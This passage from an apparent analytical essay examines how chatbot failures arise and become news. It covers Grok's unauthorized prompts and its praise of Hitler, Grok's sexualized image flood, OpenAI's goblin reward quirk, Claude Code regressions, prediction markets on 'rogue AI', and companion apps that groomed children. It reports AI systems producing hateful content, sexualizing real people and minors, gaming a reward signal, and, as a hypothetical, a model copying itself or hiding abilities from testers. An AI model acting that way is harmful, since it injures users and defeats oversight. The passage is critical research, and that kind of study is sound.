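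xAI then said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company had a review process for such changes, but it "was circumvented in this incident", according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to prevent employees from changing them without review. The Decoder (2025) reports that it also promised round-the-clock monitoring.

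The useful facts for predicting this were how many xAI employees could edit Grok's prompt and whether anything stopped them from doing so alone. Testing the model more thoroughly in April would not have helped. After the February episode, outsiders could reasonably have bet on another unapproved political instruction within the year, but they had no grounds to predict that it would concern South Africa or come on May 14.

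### Grok and Hitler

The July episode followed two separate changes, which are easy to run together. The times below are Pacific.

- July 4: Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly".
- July 6: xAI adds the line about politically incorrect claims to Grok's public prompt.
- July 7, about 11 PM: A code update brings old instructions back into use for the Grok account on X.
- July 8, morning: xAI notices the bad replies and starts to investigate.
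- July 8, about 3 PM: After 16 hours, xAI disables the account's replies.
- July 9: xAI releases a new model, Grok 4.
- July 12: xAI publishes its apology and explanation.

If xAI noticed the problem in the morning, Grok kept posting for at least three more hours. The company had promised constant monitoring two months earlier.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation. The company removed and altered lines of Grok's instructions to see which ones produced the bad replies, a method called ablation, and blamed three of them. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to answer "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, when Grok joined a thread that contained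 hate speech, these lines led it to continue in the same spirit.

This account fits The Decoder's observation that some antisemitic replies appeared without any clear prompting. A chatbot that copies the tone of a thread can produce such a reply even if the person who addresses it asks nothing hateful. Musk's explanation, that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, does not cover these replies.

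The three lines do not include the one reporters had found in the public prompt. If xAI is right, a person who read that prompt on July 7 and predicted trouble would have been right partly by luck, because the more harmful lines were hidden from outsiders and took effect only that night. Still, the public line was good evidence of what xAI wanted from Grok. A former employee told The Irish Times (2025) that staff were trying to force Grok toward a particular view without sufficient safety testing. A company working that way is likely to make more than one risky change.

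Outside experts doubted that a few lines of instructions were enough to cause Grok's outbursts. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely cause than the public prompt. He would have expected xAI to train the model against hateful replies and run a separate detector for them, rather than rely on the prompt. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had quietly begun using Grok 4. In an Associated Press story carried by Value the Markets, *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Ringer said that fixing the problem would probably require retraining the model.

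Both experts spoke before xAI had explained the code update, so they were not responding to its explanation. xAI also had better evidence, since it could run the same model with and without each line, but it published no results from those experiments. The end of the outburst does not show what caused it either, because xAI removed the old instructions and also said it had begun blocking hate speech before Grok posted it, and either step could have stopped the replies. More than a week after the outburst, The Irish Times still called its exact cause unclear.

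xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" is probably true in a narrow sense, because the company need not have changed the model that night. But another model, given the same three lines, might have matched a thread's informal tone and still refused to praise Hitler. Riedl told CNN, in a report carried by KVIA, that added words sometimes have very little effect and sometimes push a model "over a tipping point".

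Within days, Grok 4 had a related problem that required no new instruction. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation in a post of July 15. A tester asking the same question in June could not have got that result, because the meme did not exist yet. Predictions about a chatbot that searches the web therefore have to account for changes to the web as well as changes to the chatbot.

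### Slower failures in 2026

Changes to a running product also caused a less scandalous failure in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which is not quite a chatbot. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, traces some users' complaints of declining quality to three changes. On March 4 the company reduced how much the model reasoned by default. On March 26 it introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt limiting final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between steps to 25 words.

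Anthropic had tested the line about length for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After the complaints it ran a broader set of tests, removing lines one at a time, and one test showed a 3 percent drop. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to introduce riskier changes gradually.

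Some users were not satisfied with Anthropic's explanation. It did not address complaints, reported by InfoQ (2026), that Claude Code was handing work to a cheaper model more often than people expected. One commenter pointed out that a person notices a drop in quality during a conversation, but an automated process may carry the error through several more tasks before anyone notices.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

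A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit of mentioning them then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model-written answers as training examples. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause, had the habit too. The public learned of the problem when OpenAI posted a system prompt for its coding tool instructing the model not to talk about goblins, as Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* recounts.

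| Change | What users noticed | Time until the maker reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | Praise of Hitler | 16 hours |
| Grok's unauthorized prompt, May 2025 | "White genocide" in unrelated replies | Less than two days |
| Claude Code's word limits, April 2026 | Weaker code | 4 days |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery | About 5 days |
| Claude Code's memory bug, March 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |
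| Claude Code's reasoning default, March 2026 | Less intelligent work | 34 days |
| Reward for the Nerdy style, 2025 | Goblins | At least 4 months |

Shocking failures usually ended sooner, as one would expect if makers depend on users to find them. Harmful failures that are hard to notice may still be happening.

### Counting changes

If the risk attaches to changes, then the number of months a chatbot has been running is a poor measure of exposure. Suppose that each change has the same small chance *p* of causing an incident, independently of the others. The chance of at least one incident in *n* changes is then

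P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 2 percent, a chatbot has about a 10 percent chance of an incident in a year with five changes and about a 64 percent chance in a year with fifty. The real chances differ from change to change, but the count should include changes that look minor, because OpenAI thought its April update was subtle and Anthropic's third problem came from a two-sentence instruction.

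Grok's failures are easier to count than the changes to its instructions. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users on X. The failure rate would be one in ten if xAI changed Grok's instructions 30 times that year, but one in a hundred if it changed them 300 times. The prompts on GitHub can't be used to count all the changes, because the instructions that xAI blamed in July were not among those it had made public.

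Other makers' records have similar gaps. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Eight kept a public list of changes, but these lists covered new models and prices more reliably than changes in how existing models behaved, and only two companies flagged changes relevant to safety. Seven of the nine also ran a chatbot, and none disclosed which dated version of a model its chatbot was using at a given time. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the same model name, "deepseek-chat", for ten documented releases over nineteen months.

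Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes for themselves. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, a word or piece of a word, in reply. Some services also return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which are the logarithms of the model's chances of choosing them. These numbers vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers take several samples at two different times and compare the averages:

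*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later samples, and *n* is the number of tokens. The researchers test whether *S* is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the samples between the two groups many times and recalculating *S*. The method can detect a single step of further training, and checking a model every hour for a year costs about 14 cents. They monitored 189 services this way for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

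This would give a forecaster a much better count, but it has major limitations. Only 23 percent of the reachable services on one large marketplace returned the necessary numbers. The method also cannot distinguish a harmful change from an improvement. And it covers the API access that companies sell to programmers, while xAI said its July update affected the Grok account on X, so even a perfect monitor of xAI's API could have detected nothing on the night of July 7.

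The maker can do better, because it can run the old and new versions of the whole product on the same requests before the public sees the change. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of the difference:

*D* = P(*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*))

Here *x* is a request drawn from a test set, and *g* is the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a human. If 30 of 1,000 requests lead to a different type of outcome after an update, *D* is 3 percent, and somebody should read those 30. By this measure alone, the April update to ChatGPT might have looked almost perfectly safe, because both the old and new versions answered the person with the bad business plan.

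*RADE* therefore recommends also scoring the content of the answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026), an exploratory study, found that tests aimed at particular risks can expose problems that overall scores miss. These tests have to be rerun after each change, on the product with its current instructions.

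## Warnings and forecasts made in advance, and how they fared

Before the incidents with Tay, Sydney and ChatGPT's flattery, the best reasons for worry were found inside the companies or on a forum that few people read. Grok's image tools drew a public warning. Fifteen organizations wrote to American law enforcement about them four and a half months before Grok caused an international scandal by editing photographs of people to make them appear undressed.

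### The August warnings

On August 4, 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, which generates pictures and videos. Users could turn a generated picture into a video using one of four options, including one called "spicy". An xAI employee had already posted that this mode "can do nudity". The day after the launch, Jess Weatherbed of The Verge reported that it had produced topless videos of Taylor Swift on the first try, without being asked to undress her. On August 7, xAI made the tool free for everyone.

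A week later, the groups sent their letter, Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), to attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission. When the groups checked the tool on August 11, it did not offer the "spicy" option for real photographs that users uploaded, but it still made nude videos from pictures it had generated, and those could look like a real person. They wrote that lifting the limit on real photographs was a small choice xAI could make at any moment, and that it "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". They added that X and Musk tended to remove safeguards in the name of free speech.

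RAINN, the largest American organization against sexual violence, made its prediction in the headline of a statement, *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. It relied on Weatherbed's article and reminded companies that a new law, the Take It Down Act, requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a verified request.

Part of what these groups predicted had already happened. The Swift videos were publicized misbehavior, since a journalist with ordinary access had triggered the fault and reported it. It was still unclear in mid-August whether the same thing would happen to people who were not famous, and if so, when and how often. The coalition's sentence about real photographs addressed whether it would happen.

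### The flood

Besides Grok Imagine, xAI runs a Grok account on X that replies publicly when users mention it and can edit pictures. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that studies algorithms, reports that during December users increasingly asked this account to undress people in pictures. On December 28 the account posted an apology for a sexualized image of two young girls.

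On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the previous nine days and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

That night Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress. The next day she saw users asking Grok to put her in a bikini and assumed it would refuse. It complied, and when she protested on X, copycats asked for more explicit versions. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women and minors* (2026) reports her story and counts 102 attempts to have Grok put people in bikinis during ten minutes on January 2. Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with seven more.

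xAI's first reply to reports about images of children was "Legacy Media Lies". On January 8 or 9 (accounts differ) X limited the feature to paying users, and about a week later it said it would stop the account from showing real people in revealing clothes. The tool had done what users asked of it, and the company disowned the results only after governments had begun to investigate.

Three organizations measured the flood, and their figures are easy to confuse.

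| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random | 20,000, not an exhaustive collection |
| Period of those images | January 1–7 | December 29 – January 8 | December 25 – January 1 |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of anyone, including people in swimwear | Anyone in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini |
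| Share | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | None |

The Times had one AI model pick out images of women and another judge whether they were sexual, and people then checked a selection. The Center, a British nonprofit, also used an AI tool, but on a much smaller random sample, and multiplied the share it found by the number of images Grok had posted. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts for the sample as 12,995 sexualized images, 101 of them apparently of children.

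In *Grok Unleashed*, the AI Forensics study (Bouchaud, 2026), 81 percent of the people in minimal attire were women. Counting only women would lower the study's figure from 53 to about 43 percent, close to the Times's 41. So the Times's decision to count only women probably explains some of the gap between its figure and the Center's 65 percent. The Center's broad definition, which included sexual poses, and the Times's deliberate caution may explain the rest.

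The figure for children is much less certain than the total. Each image in the Center's sample represents about 231 on X, so the 101 images of children imply roughly 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the AI tool may also have misjudged ages. AI Forensics reported that 2 percent of its images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but most of those people were dressed, so that share is not comparable with the Center's figure. Bouchaud checked by hand and found 30 images of girls and young women in minimal attire, or 0.15 percent.

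None of these figures is a count of victims. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center did not look at the users' requests, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of people who don't exist. The percentages are shares of the images Grok made, so they don't show how often it complied with requests. Reuters did count requests, and found that Grok complied, at least partly, with a little over a quarter of them.

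### What the groups had foreseen

The coalition correctly identified the company and the kind of harm, and it understood that only xAI's own restraint was preventing it. It was less accurate about how the harm would happen. It expected the "spicy" video option to become available for real photographs, but Reuters and the Times describe a flood of still pictures, mostly of women in bikinis, that the Grok account posted in reply to other people's photographs.

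That setting contributed greatly to the scale. Bouchaud found that 95 percent of mentions of Grok were replies to other posts, and that nearly all of these replies came from someone other than the post's author. Everyone reading the thread could see the result and copy the request, much as Tay's users had copied one another in 2016. The August letter does not discuss this.

A strict judge could therefore rule that the condition in the letter was never met and that the warning remains untested. The groups themselves treated the condition as met. When the Consumer Federation of America and 15 other organizations asked again for enforcement on January 5, they attributed the images to the "Imagine" tool, according to MLex's *Groups urge US, state action after X's Grok produces sexually explicit deepfakes* (2026). Although choosing between these readings required a judgment after the outcome was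 known, the groups' reading is more sensible because the people in the photographs suffered the harm the letter described, whichever feature produced the images.

A later account of the warning also left out its condition. Tyler Johnston directs the Midas Project, an AI watchdog that signed the letter. He told Reuters in January that the groups had warned in August that xAI's image generation was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized". In August the groups had called it "essentially a 'nudify' app", but in a complaint about age checks, and they had predicted the torrent only if one particular change was made. Johnston's version is a fair summary, but without the condition it is a better prediction than the original.

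The letter gave no date, number or probability. A reader who checked on November 30, three and a half months later, might have considered it a false alarm, but by January 2 the warning seemed to have come true. Nobody could have predicted the date in August, because the surge began with a joke Musk made on New Year's Eve.

The scale would also have been hard to guess. Conger and colleagues compare Grok's output with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. A forecast of ten times that number would still have fallen far short of what Grok posted in nine days.

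xAI did not need a date or a number to act, however. Around New Year about half of the images in AI Forensics' sample showed people in minimal attire, and by January 13 and 14 the share was below 10 percent. A remedy that works within two weeks of a scandal could have come before it. AI Forensics argues that xAI cannot plead surprise, because users needed no tricks and the system worked as intended. This is an argument about the kind of harm, and for that the August letter is strong evidence. Dani Pinter of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation told Reuters that the episode was "entirely predictable". People often say so afterward, but Pinter's organization had signed the letter.

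The authorities acted more slowly. The coalition had written to attorneys general, among others, in August. *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes* (State AG Report) describes a letter that 35 of them sent to xAI after the flood of deepfakes, in which they cited the "spicy" mode among the company's product choices. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several plaintiffs were suing over naked images that they say Grok made from photographs of them as children.

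### A forecast with a deadline

Rob Toews, a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures, publishes ten predictions about AI in Forbes every December. The last of his predictions for 2025 was that "the first real AI safety incident will occur". In the extracts his firm published as *10 AI predictions for 2025*, he suggested that a model might secretly copy itself to another server or hide its abilities from the people testing it. He expected no killer robots and probably no harm to anyone. His prediction had a deadline, which the August warnings did not, but like them it gave no probability.

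A year later, in a review published by Radical Ventures (2025), Toews marked the forecast "Wrong". The closest case he discussed was a hacking campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude to break into organizations with little human help. He didn't count it because people had chosen the targets and Claude had done what its users wanted. He wrote that a real incident would involve an AI system "truly going rogue" and acting on its own goals against its users' intentions.

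That is narrower than his 2024 definition of the field as the risk that AI systems "begin to behave in misaligned ways that are outside of human control". Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 arguably meets the broader wording, since xAI disowned it and needed 16 hours to stop it. But Sydney's threats in February 2023 arguably do too, in which case the first incident could not have happened in 2025. Depending on the reading, the prediction came true, failed, or was already impossible when Toews made it. To his credit, he chose a reading that counted against him.

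He then added, "It will happen eventually." Without a deadline, that prediction can never fail.

### What the betting markets asked

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions about the future. A share in "yes" pays out if the event happens, so its price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. Whoever creates the question usually judges whether the event happened, which traders call resolving the market.

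One user turned Toews's prediction into a Manifold market, *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*, and promised to resolve it by whatever Toews said, even if everyone else disagreed. Traders were therefore betting on how Toews would grade himself. An early price was 48 percent, with 14 people trading, and Manifold later showed 40 percent with 18. One trader wrote that he would bet the price down to 20 percent if the criteria were stricter and the author were not the judge. Toews graded the prediction "Wrong", so the answer under the market's rule is no.

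The same trader then wrote a stricter set of questions, Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* One was whether there would be a "serious incident" directly attributable to an AI agent's misaligned behavior. "Serious" meant a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 in damage, and somebody had to demonstrate unambiguously that the system had acted maliciously and intentionally. Toews's standard covered almost every incident that would meet this one, and many others, so the price of this question should have been much lower, but it was 47 percent.

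Another trader complained that evidence about an AI system's intentions is never that direct, so no event would ever qualify, "and that will say more about the resolver than the question". He suggested using one of the public incident databases, or admitting the problem by starting the question with "Will I believe that". Both suggestions are good. Using a database at least leaves the decision to somebody who has not bet on it, though the databases differ on what counts as an incident.

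Strict wording can thus make a question nearly impossible to resolve YES, and generous wording can make it very easy. Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* stood at 89 percent with 44 traders. Its rules require only that a leading AI system, not trained to do harm, "causes or attempts to cause significant harm" and that this becomes known, although the title suggests a machine that has escaped its makers. The creator promised to read "attempts" liberally and said he would count a chatbot that started advising people not to install security updates on their phones, but not ChatGPT "occasionally" giving advice that would be harmful if followed.

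In April 2025, ChatGPT praised hunger to a user who claimed to have an eating disorder, a case that falls somewhere between those two examples. Grok's image flood arguably meets the rules as written, because a leading AI system publicly caused significant harm, but it was obeying its users, and nobody would call that going rogue. The 89 percent price may reflect traders' views about the creator's leniency as much as their views about AI.

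This is a general weakness of such markets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives the example of a question on whether Iran's supreme leader would be "out of power", which was defined to include being unable to fulfill his duties, and asks whether being stuck in an elevator for half an hour would count. Thousands of markets close each month, so the outcomes of a few are bound to depend on cases like that.

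Money thresholds remove some of the doubt about whether a forecast came true. On Manifold, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* required more than $100 million in damages during 2026 to resolve as yes, and *AI Warning Signs* covered whether an AI system would cheat somebody out of at least $500 before 2030 without being told to.

| Question | What has to happen | Price | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
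| First "real AI safety incident" in 2025 | Toews says it happened | 40% | 18 |
| Serious incident from a misaligned agent in 2025 | Death, injury or $100,000 in damage, with proof of intent | 47% | 27, across all its questions |
| "Rogue AI" incident by 2029 | A leading AI causes or "attempts" significant harm | 89% | 44 |
| Loss of control in 2026 | More than $100 million in damage | 25% | 26 |
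| Uninstructed scam before 2030 | A victim loses at least $500 | 60% | 9 |

A prediction market's price can be unreliable even when its threshold is clear. In Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, traders could bet on several deadlines. An incident that killed 100 people would also meet the threshold, because each death counts as $10 million in losses.

| Deadline (end of year) | Price | Added since the previous deadline |
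|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | |
| 2026 | 34% | 19 points |
| 2027 | 45% | 11 points |
| 2028 | 53% | 8 points |
| 2029 | 55% | 2 points |
| 2030 | 71% | 16 points |

Taken literally, the bets imply that such a disaster was eight times as likely to come first in 2030 as in 2029. There is no obvious reason for that difference, and with 70 people spread over six deadlines, a few careless bets probably explain it. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a comparison of forecasts on the website LessWrong, advises similar caution about several Manifold markets on AI disasters that had fewer than 15 traders each.

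Even the billion-dollar question required its creator to judge causes. He wrote that the answer would be no if terrorists used ChatGPT to build an ordinary bomb, because they could have used a manual, but yes if ChatGPT invented a new and much more powerful bomb.

None of these questions would have helped anyone foresee Grok's pictures. They were about escape, fraud and catastrophe, while the chatbots that made headlines in 2025 did so for flattering people, insulting them or generating images of them undressed. The August warnings were about the right problem, but neither they nor the markets included a probability for it.

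### Warnings that came to nothing

Nobody appears to have counted how many warnings about chatbots never came true. Reporters look for old warnings after a scandal, as Reuters did in January when it found the August letter, but they have no reason to look for warnings about products that caused no trouble.

Successful warnings alone cannot show whether a forecaster has skill. Suppose companies launch 200 chatbots and 20 of them cause a scandal within a year. One critic tosses a coin to choose which launches to warn about, and warns about 100. Another studies the products and warns about only 20.

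| | Warnings | Came true | False alarms | Scandals without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosser | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Careful critic | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A careful critic and someone who issues warnings by coin toss can each publish a list of ten scandals they foresaw, and the lists will look equally impressive. Only the false alarms distinguish them, since half of the critic's warnings came true but only a tenth of the coin tosser's did, the same as the share of all launches that ended in scandal.

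The August coalition probably did better than chance. It quoted Weatherbed's observation that Google's and OpenAI's video generators had safeguards against nudity and celebrity deepfakes, and it wrote about the one that lacked them. But this is only one letter. A fair test of the 15 groups would include every public warning they gave about an AI product in, say, 2025. Someone who did not know the outcomes would decide what counts as fulfilling each warning, and by when.

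Even then, many false alarms would not mean the groups had been foolish. If a letter costs $5,000 in staff time and could prevent $1 million of harm, it is worth sending whenever it has more than a 0.5 percent chance of doing so. A group whose letters succeeded only once in 100 times would spend $500,000 to prevent $1 million of harm. Advocacy groups should therefore warn about many things they don't expect to happen.

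A warning can also look wrong because the company heeded it. If xAI had responded to the August letter by stopping every version of Grok from editing photographs of real people, the misbehavior in January would not have happened, and the letter would now look like a false alarm. To tell a heeded warning from a mistaken one, a researcher would have to know what the company changed and why, and companies seldom publish that.

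Toews's safety prediction failed and the coalition's warning came true, but Toews is easier to assess because he publishes a complete list of predictions and grades all of them, including the misses. He counted six of ten right for 2024 and five of ten for 2025. However, he is his own judge, and the trader who wanted stricter criteria had found many of his earlier verdicts questionable. The ninth prediction also differs between the two lists. It is about the payments company Klarna in the December 2024 extracts and about robotaxis in the grades a year later. Because he gave no probabilities, a score of 11 out of 20 could reflect either skill at hard questions or carelessness with easy ones.

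## Which misbehavior becomes news

Predicting publicized misbehavior requires forecasting both what a chatbot will do and whether anyone will write about it, and the second is often harder.

Conversations about suicide give an idea of the gap between how often chatbots misbehave and how often the misbehavior is recorded. OpenAI has reported that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to American users of all chatbots, then multiplied by the share of poor replies in OpenAI's tests. They estimated that in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024, a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database has two matching entries for that year.

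The estimate is probably too high, because OpenAI's tests used especially challenging conversations. Even if it is ten times too high, only one bad conversation in 120,000 led to an entry. Both entries describe suicides, so a dangerous reply that was not followed by a death was even less likely to lead to an entry.

In 2025 the estimate rose by about two thirds, to 4 million, while the number of database entries rose sixfold, to 12. Use grew faster than harm, so the share of these conversations that went wrong fell from about 60 percent to 33 percent. The average conversation was probably getting safer, although anyone looking only at the database would have concluded that chatbots were getting more dangerous.

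### Where a story can stop

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture, and whether an event fits the database's definition. The last was the difficulty with ChatGPT's gibberish.

Misbehavior is hardest to detect when the user is a small child. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) describes a plush rabbit for toddlers that gave sexualized answers to questions. A toddler does not know that such an answer is wrong, so an adult has to be listening to catch it. The rabbit was one of at least 28 chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

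Attribution means recognizing that AI caused the harm. Talkie, an app from the Chinese company MiniMax, lets users talk with invented characters, often in a romantic tone. In Herald Sun's *Inside the ‘AI playground’ where chatbots encourage children to act out abuse*, an Australian teacher describes a fifth-grade boy who came to school distraught because his mother had deleted Talkie from his iPad, and with it "his girlfriend". If he had not mentioned the girlfriend, the school would have seen that he was upset but not that a chatbot was involved.

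Misbehavior also needs surviving evidence to become news. In *苹果紧急出手，超5000万下载量的AI聊天软件，竟把12岁女孩骂哭了* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes two American sisters, aged 10 and 13, who used Talkie on a hidden phone and deleted the app after each use. Their mother found out only because the younger one confessed. A company's records may last much longer. Character.AI, a bankrupt maker of similar companions, plans to sell millions of users' chat histories, and IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general have asked the court to stop the sale.

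Disclosure depends largely on people who have little reason to disclose anything. The developer of a small companion app, Seewa AI, showed reporters from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that he can read his users' conversations. He said his moderation tool had flagged one of thousands of conversations as possible child sexual abuse material. The public knows about it because he agreed to a video call with the reporters. The AI Incident Database has tried to collect companies' own accounts of incidents, but *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that it had recorded very few. The law seldom requires public disclosure. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies must report some serious incidents to the authorities, but the authorities have no duty to publish them.

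Capture depends on how a database collects incidents. The American aviation industry must report its accidents by law. AI had no such general requirement, so the AI Incident Database relied on press and research coverage, and it describes its collection as representative only of "public incidents". California now requires a handful of leading AI developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control, and a New York law follows in 2027. Neither law requires public disclosure or would cover an ordinary chatbot scandal. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named volunteers had sent in 84 percent of the AI Incident Database's submissions, and that most of them had come across an article and passed it on. The OECD's automated monitor tends to overcount. It returned 77 matches for American chatbots and self-harm in 2025, but three individual cases remained after the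 researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

### What gets through

Mengesha and colleagues also list traits that make an incident more or less likely to pass all the filters.

| More likely to enter a database | Less likely |
|---|---|
| Sudden and dramatic harm | Slow, subtle harm |
| Something new | A chronic problem |
| Plainly the work of AI | Hard to attribute |
| An individual victim with resources and a voice | Many victims, marginalized or far away |
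| Events in English | Events in other languages |
| A regulated industry or a fashionable subject | An unregulated field with few records and reasons for silence |

Harms that come out through lawsuits or academic surveys fall in between. Grok's praise of Hitler had nearly every trait in the left-hand column. Talkie is a mixed case because its victims were individual children, many with English-speaking parents, but the harm built up slowly in private. The language bias may be visible even here. Talkie is particularly popular in the United States, the Philippines and Mexico, according to the research firm Sensor Tower, but Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) mentions accounts only from parents in Australia and the United States.

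The list has no weights, so a forecaster can use it to rank two faults by how likely they are to become news, but can't get a probability from it.

### Public posts and private chats

The table leaves out whether strangers can see the output, which may be the most useful trait for chatbots. Suppose that two chatbots each give 1,000 bad replies in a year. One posts on a social network, where each bad reply has a 1 percent chance of ending up in a news story. The other chats in private, where the chance is one in a million, close to the figure for suicidal conversations in 2024. If the replies are independent, the formula given earlier for a year of changes gives the public chatbot an over 99.9 percent chance of making the news and the private one a 0.1 percent chance.

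The replies are not really independent, though. A reporter who opens an account on a private chatbot may find dozens of bad replies in an afternoon, so private misbehavior tends to reach the public rarely, but with many cases at once. Outsiders could sample Grok's posts on X without xAI's help, but to see a private chatbot's replies they have to pose as users, persuade somebody to show them a conversation, or wait for a court case.

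Misbehavior by Character.AI's bots has become news through advocacy research, journalism and lawsuits. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), researchers opened accounts as children and logged 173 instances of manipulation. A reporter at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found bots on the site that posed as human doctors and therapists. According to the Bureau's newsletter, The Spark, the company announced a ban on users under 18 a week after that story. Families had also sued over harm to their children, so the ban can't be attributed to the story alone.

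Investigators who pose as users can provoke the behavior they are looking for. The Herald Sun's reporter guarded against this by registering on Talkie as a 14-year-old girl, staying in "teenager mode" and mostly choosing from replies the app suggested. A character playing her reading teacher began grooming her in less than ten minutes. The reporter had picked a character described as "naughty", but the app then wrote most of both sides of the conversation.

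### Talkie

Talkie launched in 2023. In February 2024, Mozilla's privacy review *Talkie Soulful AI* (2024) mentioned "pretty sketchy content" on it. 凤凰网 reported that on New Year's Eve 2024, a mother named Steph found a Talkie chat on her 12-year-old daughter's phone. The girl had asked a character called Max for the nastiest thing it could say, and it told her she was useless and would never amount to anything. When she said she was crying, it apologized, called her beautiful and said she belonged to it.

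MiniMax's rules for its Talkie app forbade characters to humiliate minors. The app had an 18+ rating in both main app stores, but The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026) notes that users reported their own age. Britain's communications regulator found that about 3 percent of children aged 8 to 14 visited Talkie in a single month.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, warned in its guide to Talkie that young people might meet unsuitable content on the app. But Talkie was not among the four AI platforms that eSafety ordered to explain how they protected children. The Herald Sun investigated Talkie after that, some months before the app's removal. Talkie's developer, a MiniMax subsidiary in Singapore, did not answer the newspaper's questions.

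In November 2026, Australia's ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism took similar findings to Apple, and Talkie disappeared from Apple's store the next day. Reports differ on the date. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune puts the removal in the week of November 23. *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) cites a tracking site that recorded the app's removal from all 51 national storefronts between November 17 and 18, which would be a week before the investigation was published on November 25.

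Talkie's characters kept abusing children after the scandal, so a forecaster would have been wrong to take the app's removal as a sign that the abuse had stopped. Faisal reports that copies already on iPhones kept working, and the app was still available on Google Play, where it had more than 50 million downloads.

### Delays, and who does the finding

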